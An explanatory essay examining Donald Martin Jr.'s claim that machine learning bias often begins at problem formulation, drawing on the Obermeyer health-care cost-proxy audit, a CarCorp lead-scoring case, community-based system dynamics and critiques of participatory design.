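# Donald Martin Jr.'s argument that machine learning harms begin at problem formulation

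## What Martin claims, and the stage of development he means

Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts act on these predictions, and a system whose errors fall mainly on one group can deprive people in that group of treatment, credit, work or liberty. Researchers who try to prevent this have mostly worked on the data and the algorithm. Donald Martin Jr., a technical program manager at Google, argues that the harm often begins earlier, when a team decides what problem it is solving and what its system should predict.

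Martin joined Google's Trust and Safety organisation in 2017 to help the company understand the societal issues that affect its users. He organised a workshop for Data for Black Lives, a group of activists, organisers and engineers, on the modelling method he later proposed as a remedy. Jean-Baptiste (2019) interviewed him afterwards in *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact*. By July 2023 he headed a Google Research team called Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions. According to Google Research, the team works from the premise that anyone who wants to reduce harmful social biases must know what those biases are. He was still at Google Research in March 2025, when *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) presented a platform meant to make the method easier to use. His role may have changed since.

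### From a goal to a prediction task

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses the example of an employer that wants software to pick out good applicants for its sales staff. The example shows how much a team has to settle before it can predict anything. "Good" might mean personable, but few employers measure that, whereas most can look up how much each salesperson sold. So the team decides that the software will predict each applicant's future sales.

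That decision is problem formulation, the step in which a team turns a real-world goal into a task a machine learning system can perform. This includes choosing what to predict, which practitioners call the target variable. Here the target variable is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

In the remaining stages, the team takes the target as given. It collects data, in this case the backgrounds and sales figures of past employees. In modelling, an algorithm searches those records for characteristics that go with high sales. In evaluation, the team checks the model's predictions against records it had held back. At deployment, recruiters start using the scores, and the records of the people they hire become the data for the next version.

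Suppose that managers had always given the best territories to men. Women's sales figures would understate their ability, and the model would score female applicants too low. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the mistake, because those records contain it too. Passi and Barocas, discussing arrests as a proxy for crime, also point out that when the training and test records are wrong in the same way, a good result shows only that the model predicts the records well. The best reason for taking formulation seriously as a separate stage is that a bad target can pass every later check.

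The choice of sales figures rests on a belief that sales depend on the seller's ability and little else. Martin calls such a belief a causal theory, meaning what a person thinks, often without saying so, about the causes of a problem. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) chose the word "theory" because these beliefs are always incomplete. Nobody sees the whole of a society, and people are poor at reasoning about delays and feedback loops, in which the effects of a change come back to strengthen or dampen it.

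### How strong the claim is

Martin states his argument most directly in a short workshop paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). He and his colleagues write that formulation "can be a key source of bias", credit the finding to other researchers, and complain that few people have tried to improve the step. They describe two ways it goes wrong. First, teams shape the problem to fit tools they have already chosen, most of which work on a static snapshot of the world and so leave out feedback and delay. Second, the product managers, analysts and engineers who formulate the problem often lack the experience to foresee what a system will do to peripheral stakeholders, the people it affects who are neither its buyers nor its intended users. In October 2020 Martin made the argument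 to business readers in a *Harvard Business Review* article with Andrew Moore, then head of artificial intelligence at Google Cloud.

The wording has become stronger since. In 2020 Martin and colleagues wrote that one health-care algorithm's use of past spending as its target, in place of medical need, was "one of the core mistakes" behind its racial bias. Martin (2023) wrote in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* that the gap in understanding between developers and the people affected "was the root cause" of that same bias. Sethi and colleagues return to the indefinite article but apply the claim to AI systems generally, calling developers' lack of knowledge about society "a key root cause" of harmful bias.

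Martin's account also now places the fault earlier in development. The workshop paper places it in problem formulation. The 2023 post describes an earlier phase, problem understanding, in which a team grasps what a problem is and what causes it. This first phase influences the formulation and later choices such as the dataset and the type of model. On this account, a bad target variable is a symptom of misunderstanding the problem, and a team that misunderstood the problem before listing candidate targets could review the list carefully and still choose badly.

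Statements like these can support at least three different claims:

- **Some harms begin at formulation.** A single well-documented case would establish this.
- **Most harms begin at formulation.** This needs a count of failures across many systems, and a defensible way of assigning each failure to a stage. "A key source" and "a key root cause" give no proportion.
- **Formulation is the best place to intervene.** This could hold even if most harms began elsewhere, provided that mistakes in formulation were cheap to prevent. It could also fail in a world where most harms did begin there, if nobody had a remedy that worked.

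Martin clearly holds that some harms begin at formulation. His practical proposals depend on the claim about intervention, which the workshop paper comes close to asserting for the health-care case. It says the bad outcome would "likely" not have happened if African American community members with experience of the health system had taken an equal part in formulation. This claim is counterfactual, and the paper doesn't test it. These passages don't state that *most* harms start at formulation, though readers could naturally infer it from the talk of root causes.

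### What he took from earlier work

Others recognised the importance of formulation before Martin, and he does not claim the idea as his own. The workshop paper takes its definition of the step from Solon Barocas, a researcher on the ethics of machine learning, and several co-authors. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law article finalised in 2016, Barocas and Selbst (2014) examined how data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in records, could discriminate without anyone intending it. They summarised the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination.

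In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the commissioners that an employer looking for the "best" candidates must first give "best" a formal and much narrower meaning. Reasonable people will disagree about which meaning to choose, and some may disadvantage legally protected groups more than others. These effects are often not obvious, but designers can try to predict them, and must do so "from the very outset" to avoid them. If the trait an employer predicts has too little to do with the job, the employer cannot legally defend the resulting disparity as a business necessity, even if an algorithm made the decision.

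Passi and Barocas distinguish three possible problems with a target. It may be unevenly distributed between groups. It may be a less accurate measure for some groups than for others, as with arrests, or with the women in the poor sales territories. Or the available data may predict it less well for some people, who then suffer more of the errors.

In the testimony, though, defining the problem is only one of four routes to unintended discrimination. Past examples can reflect old prejudice or leave groups out. An employer's records can be too coarse to identify able people with unusual backgrounds. An accurate predictor can also correlate with race. A firm called Evolv found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors of staff turnover, but dropped it because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. These three problems can all arise even when the target is sensible.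 Barocas and Selbst therefore support the claim that some harms begin at problem formulation, but their list gives no reason to think that most do.

Passi and Barocas also studied problem formulation as it happened. One of them worked for six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. They describe a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor or limited credit histories. CarCorp hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

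Staff disagreed about what quality meant. They settled on whether a dealer could finance the person, and since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads, so the analysts considered whether software could predict everyone else's scores. Then market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below. But the scores came as ranges, and many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of 500. The models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help, the team decided against paying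 for more data, and two months later the company halted the project.

By then credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for the chance of a loan, which stood in for quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. They conclude that a team negotiates its target as it works, and that the available data, the cost of getting more and the needs of the business shape the target far more than anyone's values do. They never saw the staff openly debate the ethics of the choice. Neither version was clearly fairer. Matching gave most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated the dealers' existing preferences. The 500 threshold excluded everyone below it, but it might have led dealers to consider applicants unlike those they had financed before.

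The system never went into use, so the case cannot show that a formulation led to harm. It is also a single project, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others at the company. But it complicates the idea that formulation is a first step, because CarCorp's team kept reformulating the problem throughout the project in response to what it found, or failed to find, in the data.

### What he added

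Martin starts by explaining why teams pick bad targets. Drawing on psychological research, he and his colleagues argue that people infer causes from intuitive theories built on their own experience. A team whose members have led similar lives will tend to share blind spots. The longer 2020 paper lists the decisions that rest on such theories: which factors matter, whom the product is for, who else it will affect, who should be on the team, and whether machine learning suits the problem at all. Because the theories usually go unstated, nobody tests them, and teams end up deciding "based on available data, not on what might actually be relevant".

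CarCorp fits this diagnosis only in part. The rule about 500 was a causal theory in Martin's sense, picked up partly by word of mouth and then built into the target. But the team used it because dealers had no incentive to share their decisions. Talking with loan applicants might have taught the analysts much about why people have bad credit, but it would not have produced the missing records. Martin's remedy addresses beliefs, so how much it can help depends heavily on whether bad targets come mainly from mistaken beliefs or mainly from missing data and commercial pressure.

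Martin and colleagues propose community-based system dynamics as the remedy. System dynamics models problems as feedback loops, accumulations and delays, using diagrams and simulations. In the community-based form, the people affected by a problem learn to model it themselves, whereas other approaches would treat them as informants. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that relies on credit scores. When a group repays its loans, its average score rises, which leads to more loans and then more repayments. Defaults lower the score, which leads to fewer loans and so fewer later defaults. Once defaults have started to restrict lending to a group, the first loop can run in reverse, because fewer loans give people fewer chances to repair their scores.

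An outsider can point to an arrow in a diagram of these loops and dispute it. The equations behind the simulation have to be more precise. For example, the rate at which people pay off their loans is p(t) = O(t) × x / y, where O(t) is the number of borrowers at time t, x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan. If no measurement of x exists, the modellers can use estimates from people who know the situation and then check how much the result depends on them. System dynamics practice discourages leaving a factor out for lack of data, since that amounts to assuming it has no effect. The proxy in the sales example makes this assumption about territory because nobody recorded its effect.

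The workshop paper supports the method by citing its use in maternal and child health, food supply and mental health care. It gives no example of a team using the method to formulate a machine learning system. Some groups seem to learn the method more easily than others. Martin wrote in 2023 that community groups had begun drawing loop diagrams within two hours. In 2025, Sethi and colleagues reported that the notation often takes extensive training and that persuading AI practitioners to accept it had taken significant effort.

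## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Since 2020, Martin's main example has been software that helps American hospitals decide which patients get extra care. The evidence comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' 2019 *Science* paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the software's inputs, scores and target variable, and the later health of the people it had scored.

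Hospitals use the software to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, in which dedicated nurses coordinate treatment and patients get extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Ideally, a hospital would know which patients would benefit most from the programme, but that is a hard causal question. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the task becomes predicting who those patients are.

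### What the audit found

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

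To measure need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

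The gap came from the algorithm's target, which was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

The algorithm's scores corresponded to about the same costs for Black and White patients. A score R is calibrated across groups for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This roughly held for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked only costs would have found little wrong. But the scores were not calibrated for health, since Black and White patients with the same score differed in average health.

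The researchers then simulated a selection without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation relied on patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the target they were trained to predict. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

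| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting health conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. This is the best evidence in this case that problem formulation matters, because the data and the training method stayed the same.

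The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own records. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. In his slides *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)*, Martin (2025) wrongly presents the 48,772 figure as the extra disease among people the programmes did not select, compared with those they did. The figure compares Black and White patients with the same scores.

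### Martin's reading of the case

Martin and colleagues start from the goal, which they describe as better care for patients with complex needs at a lower overall cost. This goal rests on the causal belief that special programmes for high-risk patients will reduce the health system's total spending. The designers then reduced the problem of finding high-risk patients to finding costly ones. That step depended on the further belief that people with more complex needs spend more on care, whatever their background, and that nothing else affects what they spend.

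In 2023 Martin named three factors that the belief that spending reflects need leaves out: lack of access to care, lack of trust in the health system, and underdiagnosis caused by human bias. Any of them can keep spending low even when a patient needs care. An insured patient may have no transport to a clinic, or no paid time off to go. Someone who distrusts doctors may stay away. If no doctor has diagnosed an illness, the patient isn't treated or billed for it.

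Obermeyer and colleagues similarly suggest that access and trust help explain the gap in spending between Black and White patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues' own data show the spending gap but not how much each cause contributes to it.

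Underdiagnosis also complicates the repair. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have recorded. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates those patients' needs too, and a model trained on it will repeat part of the original error. Martin's insistence on understanding the problem has practical value here, because a team that merely swapped one convenient target for another could miss the remaining error.

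An invented example shows why a better cost model would not have helped. Ruth and Clara each have four chronic conditions, and Paul has three. Full treatment costs $2,500 per condition per year. Ruth and Paul get all the treatment they need, which costs $10,000 for Ruth and $7,500 for Paul. Clara lives far from a clinic and gets only 60% of the treatment she needs, which costs $6,000. The programme has two places and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs. Even if the predictions are perfect, the places go to Ruth and Paul, although Clara is sicker than Paul.

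A cruder model might use only the number of conditions each person has and the average spending of people with that many. It predicts $8,000 for both Ruth and Clara, and $7,500 for Paul. Its predictions for Ruth and Clara are each off by $2,000, yet it selects the two sickest people. If the developer improves its predictions by adding past bills, Clara loses her place. Obermeyer and colleagues write that, given the spending gap they found, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

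Predicting cost does not always produce this result. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) examined two cost-predicting models that Rode and Leida's own firm sells for use with Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoid the bias partly because they don't use past costs as an input, which would fit the example of Clara.

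But their data allow another explanation. In their age-matched sample, the two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions, and care for Black patients cost more, at $978 a month compared with $915. The spending gap that biased the algorithm's predictions at the hospital wasn't visible in this population, so using cost as the target could introduce much less bias. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that their test cannot detect undiagnosed illnesses.

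### Did the designers choose cost knowingly?

Martin wrote in 2023 that the designers' belief about spending "directly led" to the choice of target. He cites no interview with them or design document, but infers the belief from the choice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, published in 2026, makes this inference more cautiously, saying that data scientists "may not have realized" how much unequal access would affect a cost-based proxy.

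The designers may have wanted only to predict cost. The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Hospitals had reason to buy such a model because new contracts with insurers made them bear some of the financial risk of expensive patients. Insurance claims already contained the spending data. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

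Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. They also point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients for the same level of need. A designer could have known this and still chosen cost because customers wanted cost predictions, without believing that cost equals need.

The business explanation also has problems. The company's reply is hard to reconcile with the algorithm's stated goal, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as predicting complex health needs. Total cost was also a doubtful target even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had good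 reason to predict avoidable costs, and that target also raised the Black share of the top group in the experiment. If the designers misunderstood something, it may have been what the programme does. Martin and colleagues identify a belief about this in the goal but do not pursue it.

In Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But Obermeyer and colleagues had found that doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

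Martin has shown what a person would need to believe for spending to be a fair measure of need, but not that the designers believed it, so his claim that a gap in understanding was "the root cause" is too strong. Ignorance and commercial pressure could also have worked together, since a team paid to predict cost has little reason to ask who spends less and why.

### Would Black patients have caught it?

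Martin and colleagues claim that equal participation by Black community members would probably have averted the error. This is plausible because recognizing the problem requires no statistics. Anyone who has skipped appointments for lack of transport could tell a designer that low medical spending doesn't prove good health. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, made a related point to Nature, saying that such bias is hard to fix partly because designers lack diversity and training in the social and historical context of their work.

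But the participants would have had to learn that cost was the target, and then would have needed enough power to change a product that hospitals bought partly to control costs. People other than patients could also have raised the objection, such as a health economist who knew the research on spending. A developer could have raised it while working through *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

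According to Nature, Obermeyer's team found the problem by chance, during routine statistical checks while studying the care programmes. The algorithm was already in use by then, but the manufacturer could have run the same comparison beforehand on records it already held. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that developers should routinely run such tests before deployment.

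The audit also measured the harm and compared possible replacements, which a discussion with patients could not have done alone. Still, an auditor must first decide what the score should measure. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) makes defining the problem the first step in measuring bias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, warn that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. Obermeyer told *Nature* that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but choosing the variable is hard. Patients could help with that choice, for instance by describing symptoms that doctors dismissed. The case gives direct evidence that auditing works, but the benefit of participation is still a reasonable guess.

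### Use and regulation since 2019

Risk scores remained common after the study. According to a Better Care Playbook summary of research from 2022, insurers commonly use predictive models to prioritise patients for care management. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for care reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. Neither source shows how many of these models still predict cost.

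Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by race, in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a new rule under it, filed in court as *Whitman Walker Clinic 4.30.24 Notice of Final Rule* (2024), which has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations that use such tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination. These organisations may have had no say in what the tools predict. A court vacated some of the rule's provisions in October 2025, and the others remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

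The department has meanwhile narrowed protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a new final rule ends the department's use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another, as when an algorithm ignores race but still ranks Black patients too low. In October 2019, New York's regulators objected to Impact Pro partly on this ground and told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not perpetuate "racially disparate impacts" or stop using it. Under the new federal rule, a complaint about a similar score would probably need evidence that someone intended to discriminate, and nobody has produced such evidence about the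 decision to predict cost.

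## Missing societal context and the gap between developers and communities

Martin traces mistakes like choosing spending over need to a lack of knowledge about societal context. He uses this term for the changing social, cultural, historical, political and economic circumstances in which people build and use a system. The term is broad, so he and his colleagues divide it into parts that a team could look for.

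### Agents, precepts and artifacts

Martin and colleagues treat society as a complex adaptive system, whose many parts keep adapting to each other, so nobody can predict the whole from the parts. They describe this system using three elements. Agents are the people and institutions that act. Precepts are the beliefs, values, stereotypes and biases that drive and limit what agents do. Artifacts are whatever agents produce, from laws and records to software.

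Pretrial risk assessment in American courts involves agents, precepts and artifacts. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, and a judge considers the score when deciding whether to release the defendant, require bail or order detention. The agents include the judge, the defendant, the defendant's family and the company that sells the software. One precept is the court's belief that judges need help with these decisions. Another is the developer's causal theory of why people miss hearings, which may be, for example, that they are mostly trying to escape justice. The artifacts include past court records, the software and its scores.

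The three elements form a loop. Precepts shape what agents do, agents produce artifacts, and artifacts change precepts. In the example, the developer's belief about missed hearings influences the design of the score. A judge who sees a high score begins to consider the defendant unreliable and orders detention. That decision goes into the court's records, which the next developer learns from.

In 2023 Martin hypothesized that precepts are the most important of the three, especially the problems people perceive and their theories about the causes. This gives a team somewhere to start, but it doesn't help the team decide which of the many beliefs held by judges, police, defendants and relatives will matter for its product. Martin reports no test of whether teams that use the scheme make better choices.

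### Why developers leave society out

According to Martin, developers who lack the knowledge and tools to understand societal context "tend to abstract it away". Abstraction means describing something only by the features a task requires. Programmers depend on it because it lets them use a component without knowing how it works inside.

The criticism comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argued that researchers were testing models for fairness when fairness is a property of the court or workplace that uses the model. For instance, a vendor might promise that its risk scores will keep racial disparity below some limit. Suppose the software recommends detaining 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 White defendants. If judges follow all the recommendations for Black defendants but release half of the White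 defendants it recommended detaining, they detain Black defendants at twice the rate, even though the software's recommendations are equal. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap and propose that designers also model the judges' behaviour.

They give another reason for the habit. Computer scientists value portable code, and the same method can predict loan defaults, reoffending or performance at work. Software designed around the judges of one court may not suit another. Learning more about judges would help a developer who had never thought about them, but it would help much less if the developer already understood them well and still needed a product that every court could buy.

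Martin and colleagues find four weaknesses in the way companies develop products:

- The teams that fund and own products often lack diversity.
- The development process takes no account of society as a complex adaptive system.
- Teams leave their causal theories unstated.
- Companies often exclude peripheral stakeholders, including policymakers and the groups most at risk, from any meaningful part in conceiving the product.

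Martin and his co-authors leave the lack of diversity for others to address and direct their proposals at the other three items on their list. The list omits commercial pressure, although that pressure did much to shape the target at CarCorp and may have done the same for the health-care algorithm.

### The problem understanding chasm

Martin calls the result the problem understanding chasm. Developers have a shallow, quantitative understanding of a problem, while the people who live with it have a deep, qualitative one. His papers support the following argument:

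1. Everyone's causal theory is partial.
2. Developers' theories usually stay implicit.
3. The people a problem affects know about causes that developers miss.
4. A team that formulates the problem without those people is therefore more likely to get it wrong.

Communities have only partial knowledge too. A defendant knows why she missed her own hearing, but not necessarily why most people miss theirs. Martin and colleagues say that nobody's theory can be complete, so they propose combining theories, which they call collaborative causal theory formation. A defendant might mention a shift she could not leave, a clerk might know that notices go to old addresses, and a judge might know which defendants flee. Their combined theory would cover more causes than the developer's did.

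Theories can also conflict. If the police blame defiance and families blame confusing notices, a diagram can include both causes, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters. That decision requires evidence and gives power to whoever makes it.

The claim that developers' theories stay implicit may be less true than it was in 2020. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues, including Barocas and Selbst, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Passi and Barocas had seen teams neglect fairness during problem formulation, but studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams that consider biased data and possible harm to marginalised groups at that stage. Still, a team can check its data for bias without writing down why it thinks people miss hearings. The evidence is also largely self-reported. Of the 161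 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

Affected people probably know things developers don't, at least about obstacles they have faced themselves. But Martin puts a product's users on the same side of the gap as the rest of society. In the courts, the user is the judge, who may disagree with a defendant about missed hearings more than with the developer. A company could interview dozens of judges and conclude that it understood the problem without ever speaking to a defendant.

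Martin and colleagues word their conclusion as a claim about probability. Testing it would require comparing teams that formulated the same problem with and without the people affected, and Martin's papers contain no such comparison. The closest evidence is a modelling project he took part in, which shows what participants can change.

### The Data for Black Lives project

System dynamics modellers start by agreeing on a reference mode, the outcome over time that the model should explain or change. They usually draw it as a graph that shows the present trend, the trend people want and the gap between them. Then they look for the feedback loops that produce the present trend. The choice of outcome determines what the model includes.

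Modellers learned early that experts bring their own assumptions to this choice. Jay Forrester, who developed system dynamics in the 1950s, later used it to model the growth and decline of cities. Martin and colleagues recount that critics objected that the model reflected his team's worldview and neglected that of city residents. Participatory methods, including community-based system dynamics, developed in response.

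*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020), which Martin co-wrote with three others, describes a project that used this approach between September 2019 and January 2020. The project grew out of the Data for Black Lives workshop, which 70 people attended in January 2019. Three organisers held four monthly video calls about racial bias in medical algorithms and built the model between calls. Eight other people took part, with two to six on each call, and only one of them joined every call.

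The organisers first chose the accuracy of a disease-detection algorithm as the reference mode, but on the first call participants replaced it with the share of people with the disease who get effective treatment. The early model contained little except an algorithm, its training data and the patients who supplied the data, and the group mainly asked, "Where are the people?" Later versions modelled patients moving through screening, diagnosis and treatment, or to death.

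They also included trust in medical care, which the group thought depended on what people remember. The model treats the memory of deaths that people blame on poor care as a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up and drains away:

M(t) = M(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [d(s) − f(s)] ds

Here M(t) is the memory at time t, d is the rate at which new deaths add to it, and f is the rate of forgetting. A second stock holds the memory of successful treatment. The modellers assumed that people take twice as long to forget a death as a success, an estimate based on participants' experience. When good memories outweigh bad ones, trust rises, and more people seek screening, accept treatment and come back if a diagnosis seems wrong.

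The organisers simulated 20 years and introduced each policy at the start of year five. A 15% rise in the screening rate increased the share of Black patients who got effective treatment by only about 2%. The algorithm still missed cases, and treatment was no easier to get. Some of the people it missed died, which added to the memory of poor care and held back trust.

In the model, developers discover a missed case only if the patient returns with worse symptoms. Black patients returned less often because they had less trust. This made the algorithm look more accurate for them than for White patients, although the modellers had set its true accuracy lower for Black patients. When the policy was to collect new training data for each group until the algorithm seemed good enough for that group, data collection therefore slowed too early for Black patients. Basing the policy on the average across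 both groups worked better. Checking results by race is a standard safeguard, but it can mislead if errors are discovered less often for one race.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. The modellers assumed that Black Americans had lower initial trust, more memories of deaths, less insurance and poorer access to treatment. They used published data for some values and estimated others. The model left out false alarms and the quality of treatment, and it represented no particular disease, so they had no historical trend to check it against. Kuhlberg and colleagues say that the model's behaviour is sensitive to how they modelled trust. They also call it optimistic to assume that developers improve an algorithm when it fails. They did not test a deployed system, so the 2% figure follows from the group's theory and is not an estimate of what a real screening campaign would achieve.

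The change of reference mode is still good evidence that outsiders can redefine a problem, which they did in a single 90-minute call. It is weaker evidence about the role of lived experience. The participants worked in fields such as public health, education, government and technology, the organisers didn't record their race, and one organiser was an expert on racial health disparities. The insight could have come from any of these backgrounds. The group also didn't choose what a machine learning system should predict. Kuhlberg and colleagues leave proxy variables to future work, but the problem with the health-care algorithm was a bad proxy.

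### Who takes part, and who decides

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation claims to have involved people who had no real influence. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often unpaid and without knowing it. Participation as consultation is a short exercise that leaves the designers in charge. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

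They cite Martin's 2020 work as an example of consultation and the organisation Data for Black Lives as an example of justice. Four calls on a topic the organisers had helped to choose do look closer to consultation. The participants were also discussing a hypothetical algorithm, so they had no product decision to influence. Martin would presumably object that his method is meant to leave people with lasting skills.

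Two of Martin's 2020 co-authors, William Isaac and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, later helped write a broader critique, *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). It points out that invitations to participate never reach everyone and tend to miss the worst-off, people with low literacy, and those without spare time or the right contacts. Calling a group a "community" can also hide differences in power among its members. Video calls advertised by email to people who had attended a conference have this problem of reach, since the defendants most likely to miss a hearing are probably also the least likely to join a monthly call about it.

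Birhane and colleagues also worry that companies will take what communities produce and keep the profits. They contrast this with a 2018 project in New Zealand, in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. Because the speakers controlled the data, they were able to refuse when companies wanted it. A person who explains her problems in a workshop has no such control afterwards. Birhane and colleagues add that participation run by a private company cannot replace democratic decisions, particularly about the coercive use of law. A workshop with defendants might improve a risk score, but it would not give anyone the authority to decide that courts should use one.

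Cost is a further obstacle. Sloane and colleagues argue that a company may pay for consultation early on, when it helps the product, but will then expect to enter new markets without paying again. What it learned in one place becomes less relevant as the product spreads.

Martin and colleagues concede much of this. They call system dynamics "scalable" but say in the same discussion that they have not described how a global company could use their methods at scale. They warn product teams to expect "a painstaking journey". They also recognise that a precise model of a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit that group, and say that preventing this requires working with its members as partners. They don't say who should own the finished model or be able to withdraw it. In 2023 Martin still listed how to collect people's causal theories ethically and equitably as an open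 question.

### What companies do

Companies mainly consult their users. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical end users. Only 11% had involved people who were affected without being users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Most outside involvement took the form of testing prototypes or usability, which comes too late to change a system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees described setting objectives with users or affected people, and management or a customer's management had nearly always set them.

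The sample is small and mostly male and British. It probably also overstates participation, because the recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement and likely attracted people interested in it. The results support Martin's complaint that companies exclude peripheral stakeholders, but they suggest that ignorance is not the main reason, because many practitioners knew that their system affected outsiders and left them out anyway. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with the company's commercial interests. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest legally requiring developers to report at the outset how they agreed a system's objective with the people it affects.

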